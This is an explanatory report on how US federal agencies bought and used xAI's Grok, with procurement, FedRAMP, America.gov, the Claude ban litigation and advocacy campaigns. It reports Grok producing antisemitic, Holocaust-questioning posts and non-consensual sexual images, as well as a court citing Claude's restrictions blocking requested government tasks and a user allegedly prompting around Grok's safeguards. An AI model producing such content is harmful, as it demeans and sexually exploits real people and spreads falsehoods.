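As far as the records show, agencies used Grok for general office work or were still testing it. HHS listed it only on the commercial-product list, which excludes high-impact uses, so the department must have judged that neither use was high-impact. OPM made a similar judgment but used its own label. No agency reported building Grok into a specialised system, whereas the Office for Civil Rights was trying to do this with ChatGPT for its investigations.

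Because OPM's regular use began in 2026, HHS is the only civilian agency known to have reported Grok as an everyday tool for 2025.

The number of federal employees who used Grok at these agencies is unknown. HHS alone could have had a few dozen users or several thousand, depending on the range it entered on the form. The available information about rival products suggests broader access. ChatGPT was available to all staff at HHS, Claude was available to about 10,000 people at Livermore, and Copilot was the most used tool at OPM.

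None of the four agencies appears to have announced expanded use of Grok since May 2026. Only OPM and the Energy Department had later news about their choice of chatbots, and both were adding OpenAI products.

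## How Grok and its rivals were sold to agencies

Grok had powerful supporters in Washington and cost agencies almost nothing, but few agencies listed it. Price was only a small part of what an agency had to deal with before its staff could use a chatbot, and many agencies already had another chatbot when Grok went on sale.

### DOGE's early push

DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting body, was using Grok months before GSA negotiated a price for it. Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025), published on 23 May, cited three people who said DOGE's team was expanding its use of the chatbot to analyse government data. One said of the team's customised version: "They ask questions, get it to prepare reports, give data analysis." The other two said DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to use Grok, although the department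 had not approved it. These details appear in InnovationAus' republished version, *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*.

A DHS spokesperson denied the claim, saying "DOGE hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products," according to *DHS to use Musk's Grok AI tool for data analysis*, an entry in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's database of US immigration policy. The claim depends on two anonymous sources, though Reuters repeated it a year later. Both sides could be partly right, since DOGE staff might have recommended Grok without insisting on it.

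Reuters could not determine what data DOGE had given the chatbot. Five specialists in technology and government ethics told it that the arrangement could break security and privacy laws if the data was sensitive or confidential. The story also raised a possible conflict of interest, because Musk owned the company whose product his government team was promoting.

Members of Congress raised similar concerns in a 2025 letter published by the office of Rep. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. They cited reports that a DOGE staff member who also worked for SpaceX had built an "AI assistant" for his colleagues on Grok-2, an earlier xAI model, and hosted it on his own website. It is unclear whether this was the customised version that Reuters' source described. The members also warned that access to government data could give Musk's models an unfair advantage over competitors.

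DOGE's promotion of Grok seems to have had little lasting effect at DHS. In the same month as the Reuters story, the department abruptly cut off employees' access to all commercial AI tools because it suspected some of them of misusing the tools with sensitive data. Anyone there who had started using Grok on DOGE's advice would probably have lost access, and DHS is not among the four agencies that later listed it. DOGE could tell officials to try a chatbot, but a department also needs a contract and a security approval to use one regularly.

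### The 42-cent agreement

GSA's agreement with xAI, announced on 25 September 2025, let any agency buy Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. GSA described this as the lowest price and, at 18 months, the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement up to then. The agreement covered Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, then xAI's advanced reasoning models. xAI also promised introductory training, help with secure integration and a team of engineers to assist agencies that signed up.

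If all 56 agencies that submitted 2025 inventories had bought Grok, xAI would have earned $23.52. The company could make money only if agencies later moved to its enterprise subscriptions, which offered more features and allowed more requests. GSA described these subscriptions as aligned with FedRAMP and with the Defense Department's security levels for cloud services, which does not mean they were approved. xAI began seeking FedRAMP High authorisation only in 2026.

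An agency that paid the 42 cents still had to decide whether Grok was safe for its data, connect the chatbot to its systems and write rules for staff. An hour of a security officer's time would cost more than the licence. xAI's engineers could do some of the technical work, but they couldn't approve Grok for the agency.

Grok's price was also not much of an advantage, because its rivals had similar offers.

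| Chatbot | First OneGov price | Original end date | Terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 42 cents per agency | March 2027 | 42 cents per agency until March 2027 |
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | Half price, charged by usage, until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per user | 30 September 2026 | 40% discount, charged by usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | 47 cents per agency | 30 September 2026 | 47 cents per agency until 28 February 2027 |

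Grok cost 42 cents per agency, compared with $1 for ChatGPT. Claude was much more expensive than the other three because Anthropic charged for each user. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives Claude's price as $1 per user and ChatGPT's as $1 per agency. At those rates, an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $10,000 for Claude and 42 cents for Grok. Agencies nevertheless listed Claude far more often than Grok in the 2025 inventory, so price cannot have been the reason they listed Grok less often.

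Grok was also the last of the four to reach an agreement. GSA called it the "final frontier model" to join its range, with "frontier" meaning most advanced. By late September 2025, an agency that wanted a cheap general-purpose chatbot could already have bought one, and adding a second would have required another round of reviews for a tool that did much the same work.

### Cheap now, dearer later

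AI companies sold their products for almost nothing, which Reuters described as a common way for technology companies to draw agencies in and then lock them into more expensive contracts. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told Reuters that the goal was for federal employees to reach the point where they "can't imagine doing their jobs without generative AI".

By autumn 2026, two of Grok's rivals had begun to charge for use. OpenAI's $1 offer ended on 30 September. Its replacement charges agencies by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, at half the normal rate. Agencies pay no access fee and make no minimum commitment (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, which would have cost an agency with 10,000 users $1.8 million a year.

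Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount on usage. According to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026), agencies had waited anxiously for the new deals because they had come to depend on promotional prices. Charging by usage makes agencies' bills harder to predict. The research firm Gartner said suppliers do not clearly explain how they calculate token use, and an analyst at its competitor Forrester warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

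Google has kept its introductory price for longer, extending the 47-cent offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Unless Google extends it again, Grok's offer will be the last of the four introductory offers to expire.

GSA credits OneGov with $1.4 billion in savings on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. The figure probably overstates what taxpayers gained, because few agencies would have bought chatbots for all their staff at full price. But it gives a rough idea of how much the companies gave up in the hope of later sales.

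That strategy works only if people get used to the product. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT when it changed its prices. Access doesn't mean regular use, but it gave OpenAI a large group of potential paying users. When Grok's offer expires in March 2027, agencies that never adopted it can let it lapse, and xAI will have a much smaller base of users to sell to in the civilian agencies unless many more employees have started using Grok by then.

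### Routes to staff

Copilot had a further advantage because many agencies already paid for the software it works in. Microsoft's September 2025 OneGov agreement gave agencies with G5, its top government subscription, Copilot at no extra charge for up to 12 months. These agencies did not need a new supplier, and their employees could use Copilot inside Word and Outlook, which they already used every day.

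In August 2025, OPM gave its staff Copilot by adding it to the agency's existing Microsoft subscription, and obtained ChatGPT through a separate agreement. OPM could have obtained Grok only through a separate agreement, which requires its own purchase and review. It later adopted Grok, but by then employees had had the other two assistants for months.

Other large agencies had also moved early. The deployments OMB's Eric Ueland described, which reached at least 10,000 employees at each of more than three quarters of the largest agencies, took place in 2025, FedScoop reported. Grok was on sale through OneGov for only the last three months of that year, so many of the government's biggest potential customers had already chosen a product for large numbers of staff, or were about to, when it became available.

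An agency can switch chatbots more easily than it can replace a payroll system, and it can run several chatbots at once. Grok's late start would have mattered less if Grok had done something its rivals could not, or if employees had asked for it, but the Energy Department, for example, saw little demand.

### The ban on Claude

In early 2026 the government removed one of Grok's main competitors. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to run weapons that kill without human control. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from the court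 record, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government and ordered every agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Civilian agencies also began to drop Claude, though they had no part in the argument over weapons and surveillance.

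The ban on Claude is a rough test of demand for Grok. Agencies had to give it up for reasons unrelated to its performance, so those that depended on Claude had to turn to their next choice. By then, Grok had been on sale for five months, at a lower OneGov price than ChatGPT or Gemini.

### What the courts decided

The test was less clean because Anthropic sued and Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, soon halted the government's measures while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that she found the measures "illegal and baseless".

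Lin gave three grounds. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. It had not given the company the notice that due process requires. Hegseth's designation had not followed the established procedure, which made it "arbitrary and capricious" under administrative law. She noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, one of the company's newer models, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

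Lin rejected Anthropic's argument about the separation of powers. She also ruled for the government on claims against some agencies that had not acted on the ban or had taken only temporary measures. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier but objected to the broader punishment. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she barred the administration from enforcing the rules that cut the company off from federal work.

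Anthropic also challenged the Pentagon's designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, and lost. On 25 September a panel voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

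Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk of this kind, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The appeals court's decision keeps Claude out of the systems of the military and its contractors. Lin's ruling, which remained in effect after that decision, protects Claude's sales to civilian agencies. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had indicated that Trump and Anthropic were "in tune", while Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had said the company was still a designated risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

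Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. This forecast rests on a small number of cases, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands in the meantime.

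### Whether Grok gained

The clearest evidence of what replaced Claude comes from the Treasury Department. Days after the ban, a spokesperson told FedScoop that the department's software engineers were using OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and were testing Grok in place of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They might not have tested Grok without the ban.

OPM listed Grok in the same update that removed Claude, but its work on Grok had begun before the ban, so it is not a second example. Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI website, is also weak evidence of a gain. Vincent (2026) noted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had said in December 2025, well before the ban, that Grok would join the site.

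Civilian agencies also returned to Claude once they could, and an agency that has its preferred tool back has less reason to keep testing a substitute. By July the Energy Department included Claude among its AI tools for employees. HHS later gave Anthropic a contract without inviting competing bids, and GSA signed its new agreement with the company in October.

The ban might still have helped Grok in ways that are not public. Agencies rarely announce small trials, and no government-wide inventory covers the months after the ban. Some agencies may have delayed choosing a replacement because they expected the courts to restore Claude. Treasury's announcement was about programming, for which OpenAI had a specialised tool, so it is weak evidence of what other employees would have chosen for drafting or research.

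Even so, if Grok were a popular second choice, there should be more than one known trial of it from when the government ordered every agency to stop using a competitor. Treasury is the only civilian agency known to have turned to Grok because of the ban, and it has not said whether its test led to regular use.

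## Attempts to widen civilian use

In spring 2026 xAI was trying to expand Grok's use in civilian agencies. It had applied for a security approval that every agency could rely on, and it was reportedly bidding for work at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In September a White House official said that Grok was also helping run America.gov, a new government website that answers the public's questions.

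### The Agriculture Department's sponsorship

The Agriculture Department (USDA) is sponsoring Grok for FedRAMP High, the level for the government's most sensitive unclassified data. This is a step towards the FedRAMP-aligned versions of Grok that GSA (2025) promised in the 42-cent agreement.

FedRAMP exists so that agencies do not each have to examine the same cloud service from scratch. On the route xAI has taken, the supplier first needs an agency to sponsor it. It then has to put security controls in place, such as encrypting stored data or logging who opened which file. High authorization requires more than 400 of these controls, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

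An outside assessor tests whether the controls work, and officials review the documentation. If the sponsoring agency accepts the remaining risks, it signs a letter called an authority to operate. FedRAMP does its own review before certifying the product. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence, but each decides whether to allow the product on its own systems. The military has separate security levels.

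FedRAMP's public marketplace page for Grok lists its status as "Agency Auth In Process" as of 10 April 2026. The page showed no authorisation letters in August or in late November. USDA had therefore not signed its own letter, and FedRAMP's review comes after the agency signs.

Seven and a half months is not unusually long for this process. FedScoop reported that the accounting firm Schellman estimates it can take a couple of years. Two years from April 2026 would be April 2028, more than a year after the 42-cent offer expires. Agencies that wait for full approval may never be able to buy Grok at that price.

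Agencies can use Grok without waiting for FedRAMP certification, but each has to do the security work itself, which makes adoption slower and more laborious. OPM and HHS both reported using Grok, although the marketplace page shows no letter from either. They may have approved it internally without sending FedRAMP a letter, or they may be using a version other than Grok Enterprise for Government, the one under review.

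USDA's sponsorship does not show that its own staff use Grok. FedScoop called the department the "latest known user" but gave no example of use beyond the sponsorship. The three technology staff there who knew of no Grok use could easily have missed a small trial in a department of that size, but they would be less likely to miss a chatbot in wide use. The department could have corrected them when Reuters asked how often employees used Grok, but it did not answer that question and said it was "proud to sponsor Grok."

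### Where the rivals stand

Some of Grok's rivals have taken a faster route called FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025. The older process, Rev5, relies heavily on written descriptions of each control. Under 20x, suppliers show measurable results, and software checks much of the evidence.

FedRAMP also renamed its levels in 2026. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports the status of several AI products in early November, and the table compares them with Grok.

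| Product | Route | Level | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Enterprise for Government | Rev5, with an agency sponsor | Class D (High) | In process, no authorisation letters |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | 20x pilot | Class C (Moderate) | Certified |
| Perplexity Enterprise and its API | Full 20x | Class C (Moderate) | Certified |
| Gemini for Government | 20x pilot | Class B (Low) | Certified |
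| Anthropic's own service | 20x | Not reported | Process begun |

An API lets an agency build a model into its own software. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorisation on 27 April, 17 days after the date on Grok's marketplace page. About six months later, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to gain a Class C certification under the full 20x rules. The certification allows GSA and USDA to use Perplexity's products, so Grok's sponsor can already choose a competitor.

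xAI is not as far behind as the table suggests, because the companies are not all seeking the same authorisation level. xAI chose High, the most demanding level, and with it a slower route. No product had reached High through 20x by early November. If xAI succeeds, agencies will be able to use Grok for data that OpenAI's Moderate authorisation does not cover.

OpenAI also had a head start. In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set several conditions, including demand from at least five of the large CFO Act agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The supplier also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise qualified at once. OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November 2025, and the product reached Moderate just over eight months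 after getting priority. Grok has so far spent slightly less time than that in a harder process.

The demand condition favours products that agencies already want, and Grok, which went on sale in late September, could hardly have met it at first. By spring 2026 xAI might have had a case. FedScoop named five CFO Act agencies with some involvement with Grok, namely Agriculture, Energy, HHS, Treasury and OPM. But Treasury was only testing it and Energy's use was a pilot at one laboratory, so FedRAMP might not have counted either as demand. In June ChatGPT Enterprise was still the only service on the priority list, so Google and Anthropic had not obtained this help either.

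Agencies could get rival models without waiting for their developers to finish a FedRAMP review, because a cloud provider that already has an authorisation can host another company's model. Much of the security work then carries over. GSA's shared AI service, USAi, offers models "hosted in secure FedRAMP authorized environments". In November 2025 its website featured one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none from xAI.

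Agencies listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's products far more often than Grok in the 2025 inventory, even though OpenAI received its FedRAMP Moderate authorisation four months after the reporting deadline and Anthropic had still not finished its own review in November 2026. The lack of a completed FedRAMP review for a company's own service therefore cannot by itself explain Grok's low count. A better explanation is that rivals had other approved routes into government, while Grok had few or none.

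Some departments have also built their own chatbots on rival models, such as the State Department's StateChat. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the government technologists she talks to use tailored tools like this one, and that "those aren't built on Grok". Even with FedRAMP High authorization, xAI would have to persuade these departments to replace or add to a system that already works.

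### Whether low use points to weak security

Vineet Jain, the chief executive of Egnyte, told Reuters that the low use of Grok recorded in the inventory "suggests the model lacks the security rigor required at the federal level" and would be a red flag for some corporate buyers.

The inventory can't support that claim. It mostly describes 2025, before xAI's FedRAMP review began, and it does not record why an agency chose one chatbot over another. An agency might have passed over Grok because of its security, because staff already had another chatbot, or because few people asked for it, as at the Energy Department.

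No assessor is publicly known to have failed Grok, and USDA has not withdrawn its sponsorship. Jain's company sells AI-powered software to businesses, so he is not a neutral judge of another AI supplier. Reuters did not report that he had examined Grok's security.

There is no good public evidence that Grok is secure, either. Security staff may reasonably hold off until an outside assessor has tested it, so an agency's decision to wait does not mean it has found a fault.

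FedRAMP would also not address some of the main objections to Grok. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the chatbot's biased outputs could be an obstacle, and that approving it would "undermine public trust" in how the government adopts AI. FedRAMP's controls protect data and computer systems, so Grok could satisfy all of them and still give slanted or false answers. An agency would have to test for those separately.

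### The Veterans Affairs bid

In April 2026, the month Grok's FedRAMP status began, xAI lost a bid to build a product on Grok for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The person said the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. VA did not directly answer Reuters' questions about its use of Grok.

The whole account comes from one unnamed person. Reuters did not report what the product was for, which company won or how many others had bid. VA's failure to answer neither confirms nor contradicts the story. The lack of other evidence is not very suspicious, because agencies seldom announce which bidders lost.

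If the account is right, it is more damaging to Grok than a missing inventory entry. The inventory doesn't list products that an agency considered and rejected, so a missing entry could mean either rejection or lack of interest. In this case, a large department would have compared Grok with a set of requirements and concluded that it fell short. VA is also one of the agencies with the most AI use cases, which makes it a valuable customer. A system built on Grok for one department's needs would have been a more substantial use than the drafting and general research that other civilian agencies have reported.

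The lost VA bid is weak evidence for any particular flaw in Grok, because Reuters' source did not say which requirement Grok failed. If VA wanted a finished FedRAMP authorisation, xAI could not have supplied one in April, and the loss would reveal little about the model itself. A failure on accuracy would be much more serious, because VA runs hospitals.

### America.gov

America.gov, which President Trump launched on 29 September 2026, could bring Grok to far more people than any employee chatbot. Visitors, who do not need an account, type or speak a question and receive an answer drawn from about 29,000 government websites, with links to the official pages. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that visitors can also upload a PDF, such as a letter from an agency, and ask about it.

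The National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and engineers, built America.gov, and GSA operates it. Scribner (2026) noted in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the site does not prominently identify the AI models behind its answers.

Kelly (2026), in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, announced on Google's blog that the site uses Gemini. Three weeks later Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public-sector business, repeated this at a conference where GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, also spoke and called America.gov his "moonshot". Will (2026) reports her remarks in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*.

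The evidence for Grok is thinner but still fairly good. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, told CNBC that Gemini and Grok power the site. Scribner cites both CNBC and the Wall Street Journal for the same statement. Gebbia is a government official describing a government project, and he had no obvious reason to invent a second supplier.

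24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) reports that Elon Musk shared a post on launch day saying Grok "is helping power" the site. The post adds little evidence, because another account wrote it and its next line refers to Gebbia. The claim about Grok therefore comes from a single official, Gebbia, while Google has confirmed its own role directly.

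Gebbia's statement is the closest thing to an official account of the models, but it leaves out what each one does. Grok might answer half the questions, or it might have a smaller role, such as checking Gemini's answers or taking over when Gemini is unavailable. Neither GSA nor the White House appears to have published how the work is divided, so there is no sound basis for calling Grok the site's main model or a token addition.

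On the site's first day, the Associated Press asked the chatbot about the 2020 election. It replied that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome, which contradicted Trump. Stan reported that the site began to decline "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Whoever runs the site evidently changed its instructions or filters within hours. Outsiders still cannot tell which model wrote the first answers, so those answers are not evidence about political bias in either Grok or Gemini.

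The size of the audience is also uncertain. Google wrote of helping 100 million people, but this describes the public the site is meant to serve, not the number of visitors. Even a small fraction of that number would exceed the likely number of federal employees using Grok in civilian agencies. But these users would be members of the public who did not choose Grok and may not know it is there, so their visits would not show that civil servants had adopted it.

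It is unclear how Grok's role on the site fits with its unfinished FedRAMP review. GSA may access the model through a different cloud service, or it may have decided on its own to accept the risk. The risk is smaller than in many government systems because the answers come from public web pages, although letters visitors upload could contain private information.

Security will matter more in 2027, when the government plans to let people complete applications and renewals through America.gov, including for passports and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. Trump's executive order gave OMB 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect their services. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year but exempts tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies. It also forbids the site from creating a central system of records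 on Americans. If the service still uses Grok then, GSA will need stronger grounds for trusting Grok with personal data than for letting it answer general questions.

America.gov is xAI's largest known opportunity in the civilian government so far, but Google also works on the site and has used the project to promote its other products. In October, Google introduced Gemini for government services, a set of tools for tasks such as interpreting policy and processing documents. It said HHS, one of the few agencies to have listed Grok, was already using the tools.

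America.gov is too recent to appear in the 2025 inventory, and GSA could report the whole site as a single use case in a later inventory.

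## The campaign to remove Grok from government

While xAI was looking for more federal work, a coalition led by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was asking OMB to stop agencies from using Grok. The coalition wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, three times between August 2025 and February 2026. The first letter had 32 signatories, the second 25 and the third 30. Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights signed all three.

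Axios (2025), which broke the news of the first letter, noted that most of the groups object to many of President Trump's policies. But the groups based their case on his administration's own AI rules.

### The posts of July 2025

In early July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. It called itself "MechaHitler", wrote "Heil Hitler" and claimed that Jews run Hollywood. The Independent attributed the messages to an update that was meant to make the chatbot less "woke" but went too far. xAI apologised and blamed a change to its code, while Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

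xAI may have lost an early deal with GSA because of the episode. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that the two sides had met on 4 June and that a contract document on a reseller's website was marked "GSA Approved" with the date 26 June. In August GSA announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but not with xAI. Two sources told Wired they believed GSA had dropped a planned agreement with xAI because of Grok's hateful remarks. GSA did not confirm this. It told FedScoop that nobody should read a model's absence as "exclusion or a final determination", and about six weeks later it announced the 42-cent agreement.

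### The argument in the letters

In the first letter, dated 28 August 2025, Public Citizen (2025) and its allies start from two OMB memoranda. M-25-21 requires an agency to stop using an AI system if it cannot properly reduce the risks, and M-25-22 applies the same standards to AI that agencies buy. The letter then turns to Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump had signed on 23 July. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. (The letter gives its number as 14099, a mistake that the later letters correct.)

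Besides the July posts, the letter cites Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, its questioning of the Holocaust death toll, its climate-denial talking points and its creation of sexual images of people without their consent. It adds that xAI had refused to release safety tests and that the government had published no evaluation of Grok. The groups conclude that Grok cannot meet the administration's standards and ask OMB to ban it across the federal government.

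According to the same letter, agencies should trust no large language model until Congress passes strong regulation. That position would also rule out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The letter makes a case against Grok but does not compare its record with those of its rivals, and an agency would need that comparison to choose between them.

GSA signed its agreement with xAI four weeks later, and the coalition wrote again on 29 October. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) relies heavily on Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. When Senator Jacky Rosen gave him examples of Grok's antisemitism, he replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". The letter treats his reply as an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs violate the order.

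Kratsios agreed that the examples were the kind of behaviour the order was meant to prevent, and he told Senator Ed Markey that a model would violate the order "if" it was not truth-seeking or accurate. He did not say that the product GSA was selling had failed. Markey had shown him a post in which Grok said it was trained as a conservative alternative, but chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable.

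The coalition also changed its demands. The October letter sought a suspension until OMB had determined whether Grok complied, rather than an outright ban. It also requested publication of any safety tests and an explanation for Congress. The February letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), added a request for a formal investigation into Grok's failures and how GSA came to approve it. These requests are easier to defend than a ban because OMB could grant them without first agreeing with the groups' judgment of Grok.

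### How well the rules fit

When the coalition first wrote, OMB had not yet told agencies how to apply the executive order. It did so on 11 December 2025 in a memorandum, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which requires agencies to put both principles into any new solicitation or order for a language model. Agencies must also ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, documentation of the model and its risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs.

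Under the memorandum, an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A company that apologises and changes its model, as xAI said it had done, has not clearly given grounds for termination. The test in the letters is stricter than the one OMB adopted, because Grok's record alone is enough to disqualify it.

Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls this a "massive loophole" and gives xAI's 18-month agreement as an example. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed all three letters. The loophole may be smaller than she suggests, since the memorandum covers any "order" issued after 11 December. An agency that first bought Grok in 2026 would seem to have to include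 the new terms, even though GSA had negotiated the price earlier.

Hickok's complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because vendors supply most of the information about their own models and OMB set no minimum level of detail. She writes that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the usual summary of a model's training and risks. In a later document, xAI acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave little detail on what it had done about them. The updated version for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

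The order's two principles also apply unevenly to the incidents. False claims about the Holocaust plainly conflict with truth-seeking. The neutrality principle is narrower because it forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments. xAI could argue that it had not broken that rule if the July posts came from a coding mistake. The coalition would have a stronger case if xAI had deliberately tuned Grok's politics, but that would be difficult to prove from outside the company.

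Sexual images do not fit either principle well, and OMB wrote the December memorandum mainly for models that produce text. For the images, the coalition relies on the older rule about risks that an agency cannot reduce. But OMB regulates AI largely by use and reserves its strictest safeguards for high-impact uses, and no agency has reported a high-impact use of Grok. An official could reasonably say that drafting a memo with Grok carries little risk of producing such an image. The coalition answers that a system capable of sexualising children does not meet the minimum standard for any federal use. That is partly an argument about which companies the government should do business with, which the OMB rules do not settle.

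### The sexual images and the lawsuits

xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's later lawsuit. Within weeks people were using them to make realistic sexualised pictures of real women without consent, and researchers warned that some pictures appeared to show children. The February letter puts the rate at about one non-consensual image a minute on 28 December. The figure comes from Copyleaks, a company that detects deepfakes, which estimated the rate "at one point" that week, so it is not a count for the whole day.

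In January, Musk announced that xAI would limit the image tools to paying customers. Several countries moved to block Grok. The Yale regulation blog Notice & Comment reported that authorities in the European Union, India, Malaysia and Britain had opened inquiries. French authorities searched X's offices in Paris, according to a Lawfare article by J.B. Branch, who works on the campaign at Public Citizen.

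California's attorney general also announced an investigation in January. His office had given no public update by late November, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026).

Private lawsuits have moved further, though the known rulings are procedural. In one proposed class action, women are suing over sexual deepfakes of themselves. In July 2026, a federal judge in California let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September, the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

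Three Tennessee teenagers filed another class action in March. Theirs appears to be the lawsuit that gained two more plaintiffs in July (SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs*, 2026). One of the new plaintiffs, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at age 11. Another proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI reuses such images to train Grok (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

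xAI puts the responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man who was already facing criminal charges, alleging that he had written prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was defending itself elsewhere, including in the High Court in London, against claims that the developer must answer for what its users make.

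Virginia and Oregon brought the newest cases on 23 November 2026, under their consumer protection laws. The defendants include SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence), which seems to be xAI's new name. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users and advertised a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity, and it seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company told the Associated Press that such material "has no place on X or in Grok" and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Both attorneys general are Democrats, and no court has yet ruled on their claims.

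These cases concern xAI's public product. Even if the plaintiffs win, the judgments would not by themselves remove Grok from federal agencies, though an agency could consider them when it next chose a supplier.

### The government's answer

Public Citizen told Decrypt that OMB had not replied to either of the first two letters by November 2025, and no reply to the third has become public. OMB's December memorandum came six weeks after the second letter, but the executive order had already required it, and it does not mention Grok.

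GSA has defended its choice in general terms, calling "widespread access to advanced AI models" essential to efficient and accountable government when it announced the xAI agreement. It also told Fortune (2025) that it liked "strong competition and market tension", and that it kept these deals short so that no model would dominate. Having several suppliers protects agencies because they can drop one whose model causes problems. But agencies could already choose from several rivals, so the benefits of competition don't prove that they needed Grok.

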